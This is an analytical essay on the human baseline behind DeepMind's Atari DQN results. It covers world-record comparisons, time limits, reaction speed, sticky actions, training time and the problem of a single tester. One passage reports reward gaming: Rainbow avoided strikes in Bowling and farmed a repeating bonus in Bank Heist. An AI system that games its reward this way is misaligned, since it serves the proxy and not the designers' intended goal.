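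The forecast was also less precise than a single date suggests, because very few people made it. In the survey, 19 people estimated how many years it would take for the chance that the task was feasible to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Another 20 estimated the chance that it would be feasible after a given number of years. Both groups gave a 50% chance after ten years, but the first gave a 90% chance after 15 years, while the second gave only 60% after 20. Across the whole survey, people tended to give earlier dates when asked for years than when asked for probabilities.

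Published medians for the forecast range from Grace's 2026 to late 2033. The two wordings of the question agree at the 50% mark, so they cannot explain this gap alone, but the way the answers were combined may. Grace reports the median answer to each version. An analyst could instead draw a probability curve for each respondent and average the curves, and a few people who expected a very long wait would then make the date later. The second version is especially sensitive because its median probability rises so slowly, from 50% after ten years to 60% after 20. If the ten-year median had been 45%, a straight line to 60% would reach 50% more than three years later. With 20 respondents, one or two different answers could make that much difference.

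## How well the human baseline holds up

### The tester's skill

DeepMind's tester was a long way from the best human players. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, took the world records for 58 Atari games from Twin Galaxies, a website that lists video game records. They put these on the usual human-normalized scale. The median record came to about 4,400% and the mean to about 99,300%. They therefore proposed a world-record baseline, which changes only the top of the scale:

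record-normalized score = 100 × (program − random) / (world record − random)

"Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?" (2019) compared Rainbow, a successor of DQN that combines six improvements, with human world records. Rainbow's median score was about 200% on the usual scale, where 100% is the human baseline, but only 4.2% when 100% was the world record. It beat the record in two of the 58 games.

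The tester would also score badly on this scale. If the median record is 44 times as far above random play as the human baseline, the baseline is about 2.3% of the way from random play to the record, and Toromanoff and colleagues class any program below 10% as "poor". Rainbow's 4.2% is a little under twice the tester's 2.3%, so its low score mostly reflects how far the tester was from the record.

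Later programs came closer to the human world records. Fan and Xiao (2022) report in *Generalized Data Distribution Iteration* that GDI-H3, the program with the highest mean score in the 2022 AI Index, beat the human world record in 22 of the 57 Atari-57 games. In *Learnable Behavior Control*, Fan, Zhuang and colleagues (2023) raised the number to 24 with a program called LBC, which trained on a billion frames, or about 193 days of play. That seems to be the highest count published so far, and it leaves the human record unbroken in 33 games.

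A few huge scores can inflate a mean measured against the records, just as they can inflate one measured against the tester. Fan (2021), in *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari*, gives GDI-H3 a mean of 154%, although it beat fewer than half of the records. Researchers often limit this effect by capping each game at 200%. With that cap, Lin (2025), in *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence*, puts LBC's mean at 76.67% and finds no program that averages 80%. The choice of baseline can also change which program looks better. Fan notes that DeepMind's MuZero has a much higher median than GDI-H3 when measured against the tester, but a lower one against the records.

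Some of the shortfall comes from the training method. In Bowling, Rainbow learned to avoid strikes because its training, like DQN's, counted any reward above 1 as 1. Knocking the pins down one at a time therefore earned more training reward than a perfect game. In Bank Heist, Rainbow collected the same reappearing bonus until time ran out.

A world record is a very strict standard. Toromanoff and colleagues say that players needed several hours of play to set the records, and very few people could match them. The records are the right test for a claim that a program plays better than any human. DeepMind claimed only that DQN was comparable to a professional games tester, so the records don't refute its claim. They do weaken later claims that a program was superhuman because it beat the tester.

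It isn't clear how skilled the tester was. DeepMind's paper describes the tester as a professional. Toromanoff and colleagues label the baseline "beginner" in one of their charts, Fan calls it the human average, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) calls it expert. There is no way to tell which label is right, because the baseline is one person's average scores and there is no information about that person.

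### Time limits, reaction speed and a repeatable emulator

In 2015 the five-minute limit applied to both DQN and the tester, so it did not directly favour either. Later researchers usually gave their programs 30 minutes, as *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) still does. The time limit matters most in games such as Atlantis and Enduro, where a good program never dies and its score grows roughly in proportion to the time allowed. If random play scored nothing and a program earned points at exactly the tester's pace, it would get 100% of the original tester's five-minute score after five minutes and 600% after 30, with no difference in skill. Nobody has published how long the human played to produce the second table of human scores.

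Any limit on episode length also hides differences between strong programs. Toromanoff and colleagues point out that several programs have almost the same score in Atlantis and Video Pinball because they all survive until time runs out. They recommend removing the limit and stopping an episode only after five minutes without reward. They had to add the five-minute rule because the emulator sometimes froze Battle Zone, and more than 20 hours of random actions did not end the episode.

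More time did not bring Rainbow much closer to the records. In tests, its median score relative to the records was 2.35% with five minutes of play, 2.61% with 30 and 2.83% with no limit, and the number of records it beat rose from none to one to three, so something other than the time limit held it back in most games. There is no such test for people, and nobody knows how far ahead of the tester a record-holder would have been after five minutes. The 4,400% figure therefore reflects both skill and hours of extra play.

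DQN had a clear advantage in reaction speed. The emulator waits while the program calculates, and the chosen action takes effect immediately. Since DQN made a new decision every four frames, it could respond to anything on the screen within 67 milliseconds. A person takes longer than that to see something and start moving. The advantage probably mattered most in fast games such as Breakout and Boxing, but its size is unknown because the 2015 paper did not test DQN with a human-like delay. *Towards Game-Playing AI Benchmarks via Performance Reporting Standards* (Volz and Naujoks, 2020) cites an argument that no match between a human and an AI can be fair in every respect, partly because they use such different interfaces.

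Because the emulator is repeatable, a program can also score well by memorizing moves. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2018), Machado, Bellemare and colleagues built a program called the Brute to show how well this works. It records the action sequences it has tried, follows the best one so far and occasionally tries a random change. With no randomness in the emulator, one attempt is enough to establish a sequence's score. In an earlier test, the Brute outscored the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

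DeepMind's idle starts were a weak defence against programs that memorize their actions. Machado and colleagues note that programs like the Brute still do well with idle starts, and that in Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, idling at the start has no effect. DQN's random actions were a better safeguard. An experiment that Machado and colleagues reproduce found that making one action in 200 random was enough to derail a memorizing program. DQN's tests made one in 20 random.

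Their own solution is called sticky actions. On every frame there is a one in four chance that the emulator ignores the program's new action and repeats the previous one. They trained the Brute and DQN for 50 million frames with and without this rule:

| Game | Brute, repeatable | Brute, sticky | DQN, repeatable | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
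| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

With sticky actions, the Brute's scores collapse and DQN's hardly change, which is good evidence that DQN's method does not depend on memorized sequences. This doesn't rule out memorization in the 2015 networks, because Machado and colleagues trained new ones with sticky actions, and DeepMind's originals did much worse from a human's starting positions. Sticky actions also barely slow reactions, since a one in four chance of repetition adds an average delay of a third of a frame, or about six milliseconds.

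Other changes in the rules lowered DQN's scores more. Machado and colleagues averaged the scores at the end of training instead of saving the best network, and they recommend ending a training episode only when the game is over, not when the player loses a life. After 200 million frames, their DQN averaged 1,486 points in Seaquest, compared with 5,286 for DeepMind's. Relative to the original tester, DQN's score fell from 26% to 7%. Sticky actions probably didn't cause the drop, since they made no difference in Seaquest after 50 million frames.

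### 926 hours of practice against two

DQN practiced each game for about 926 hours, roughly 460 times as long as the human tester, who had about two hours. It made 50 million decisions in training for each game, and each decision lasted four frames, for a total of 200 million frames at 60 frames a second. DQN also trained on each moment of play about eight times, because it used 32 stored records for every four decisions it made.

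Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016), in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, used this gap to argue that DQN and people learn in different ways. Their example is Frostbite, in which the player builds an igloo by jumping on moving ice floes and must get inside before time runs out. After all its training, DQN reached less than 10% of the human score. A later version with improved experience replay reached 83%, but it also learned slowly. It was under 3.5% after two hours, at 19% after 116 hours and at 46% after 231 hours. Random play would have reached about 1.5%.

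Two of the paper's authors then tried Frostbite themselves, after each watched about two minutes of expert play on YouTube. One scored 3,520 after five minutes of practice and 7,810 after 15. The other scored 4,060 after five minutes and 6,710 after no more than 20. Both therefore beat the professional tester's average of 4,335 within 20 minutes. The experiment was informal and compares single games with an average, but it casts doubt on whether the tester played Frostbite at an expert level.

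Lake and colleagues suggest that people quickly work out what the objects and the goal are, then plan. DQN relied on the points that Frostbite awards for each floe, and without them it would have had to build a whole igloo by accident before it learned anything. A person can also switch at once to a new goal, such as getting the lowest score or only just beating a friend, while DQN would need retraining. Lake and colleagues expected that even changing the colour of the objects would ruin its play. Later tests support the general point that changing a game can defeat a trained program. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* found that two programs that scored 33 in Freeway scored 0 when the cars stopped moving, which should make the game easier.

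A reviewer of Lake and colleagues' paper objected that the comparison is unfair, because people come to a new game with years of relevant experience and DQN starts with none. Lake and colleagues agreed and replied that this was their point, since people never start from scratch and a machine meant to learn like a person should not either. Both sides are right about the facts but disagree about what "human-level" should mean. DeepMind's scores still measure how well DQN played after training, but the 926 hours it trained for rule out the conclusion that it learned as well as a person.

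Each of DeepMind's 49 networks was a specialist, with 926 hours of practice at a single game, which weakens the argument that world records are an unfair standard because specialists set them. A person with that much practice would probably play far better than the tester did after two hours. Later programs had even more practice. Fan calculates that Agent57's 100 billion frames come to 52.7 years of play.

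*Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency* (2020) cites a 2017 study by Tsividis and colleagues for the finding that people reach an acceptable level in these games within minutes, while programs need days of play. But its own experiments show that programs can learn from somewhat less data than their reputation suggested. In games such as Pong and H.E.R.O., an existing method could match its usual results with 5% to 10% of the usual data.

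### The two-hour test

In 2020 Kaiser and colleagues introduced a test that gives programs about as much practice as the human tester had. It allows 100,000 decisions in each of 26 games. At four frames per decision, that is 400,000 frames, or 111 minutes of play, per game. The first program built for the test, SimPLe, had a median score of 14.4% of the human level.

In *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), Ye, Liu and colleagues presented EfficientZero, the first program to reach human level on the test. It learns to predict the results of its actions and uses those predictions to search ahead before it moves. They report a mean of 194.3% and a median of 109.0%, close to DQN's results with one five-hundredth of the data. EfficientZero beat the human score in 14 of the 26 games.

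*Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) describes BBF, a descendant of DQN with a much larger network, which reached human level without searching ahead. Here too, the average was high despite many losses. BBF's interquartile mean was above 100%, but it outscored the human in only 12 of the 26 games.

Giving BBF and the human tester two hours of play each is fairer than the original comparison, but it doesn't make their training equal. BBF makes eight training updates for every decision, while DQN made one for every four decisions, so BBF gets 32 times as many updates out of the same amount of play. The two hours also exclude all the play that researchers use while they develop a program and choose its settings, as well as everything the tester already knew about ladders, balls and enemies.

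Researchers still use the test, and many programs still fall short of the human in a typical game. *Learning Transformer-based World Models with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2025) introduced TWISTER, which has a mean of 162% and a median of 77%. These were the best results for programs that learn to simulate the game but do not search ahead, though both are below EfficientZero's. Performance also remains uneven across games. *NASDAQ* (June 2026) reported that a program of the same name averaged 75 points in Boxing, where the human in the second table has 12, but only 1,183 in Alien, where the human has 7,128. In Freeway it averaged 13, with an uncertainty range of 0 to 25. A program gets no reward in Freeway until it has crossed the whole road, so a run can end before the program has learned anything.

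A good score after two hours doesn't show that a program understands the game in the way Lake and colleagues had in mind. Lu and colleagues took five programs that learn by simulating Pong, froze each one's simulation and trained a new player entirely inside it. A player trained in an accurate simulation should do well in the real game, but with the new player, STORM's score fell from 18.7 to −21, the lowest possible, and TWISTER's from 17.7 to −13.3. In some simulations the ball disappeared or changed direction for no reason. The original programs may have coped partly because they kept correcting their simulations with new experience of the real game. That is not the whole explanation, because when the researchers froze the simulations partway through training, some programs got worse but at least one did not.

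### One tester and 20 episodes

Volz and Naujoks say a good test of game-playing AI should include baselines from some human players and from simple programs, with enough repetitions to give reliable statistics. Small changes to a game, such as a different colour for an object, should not affect the results much. They also say researchers should disclose known biases and how much computing power a program needs.

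DeepMind's study meets part of this standard. It includes a random baseline, describes the test conditions clearly and uses the same emulator for the human and the program. But it has only one human player, gives no measure of how much that player's scores varied and includes no games with altered graphics. The evidence for the program is also limited, since Machado and colleagues point out that the original DQN results came from a single training run. In their own five runs of Asterix, the scores varied widely, with an average of 2,867 and a standard deviation of 1,355.

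The 20 episodes per game cannot make up for having one tester. They reduce the effect of lucky and unlucky games, but not the effect of having picked an unusually good or bad player. If *b* is the standard deviation of skill between testers and *e* is the standard deviation between one tester's episodes, the uncertainty about the average tester's score is:

one tester, 20 episodes: √(b² + e²/20)

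20 testers, one episode each: √((b² + e²)/20)

Suppose both *b* and *e* are 1,000 points. The uncertainty with one tester is then about 1,025 points, and even a million episodes would not bring it below 1,000. Splitting the original number of episodes among twenty testers would reduce it to about 316 points, but would take 20 times as much practice, or about 1,960 hours across the 49 games instead of 98. Three testers would have needed only 294 hours and given at least a rough idea of how much professional testers differ.
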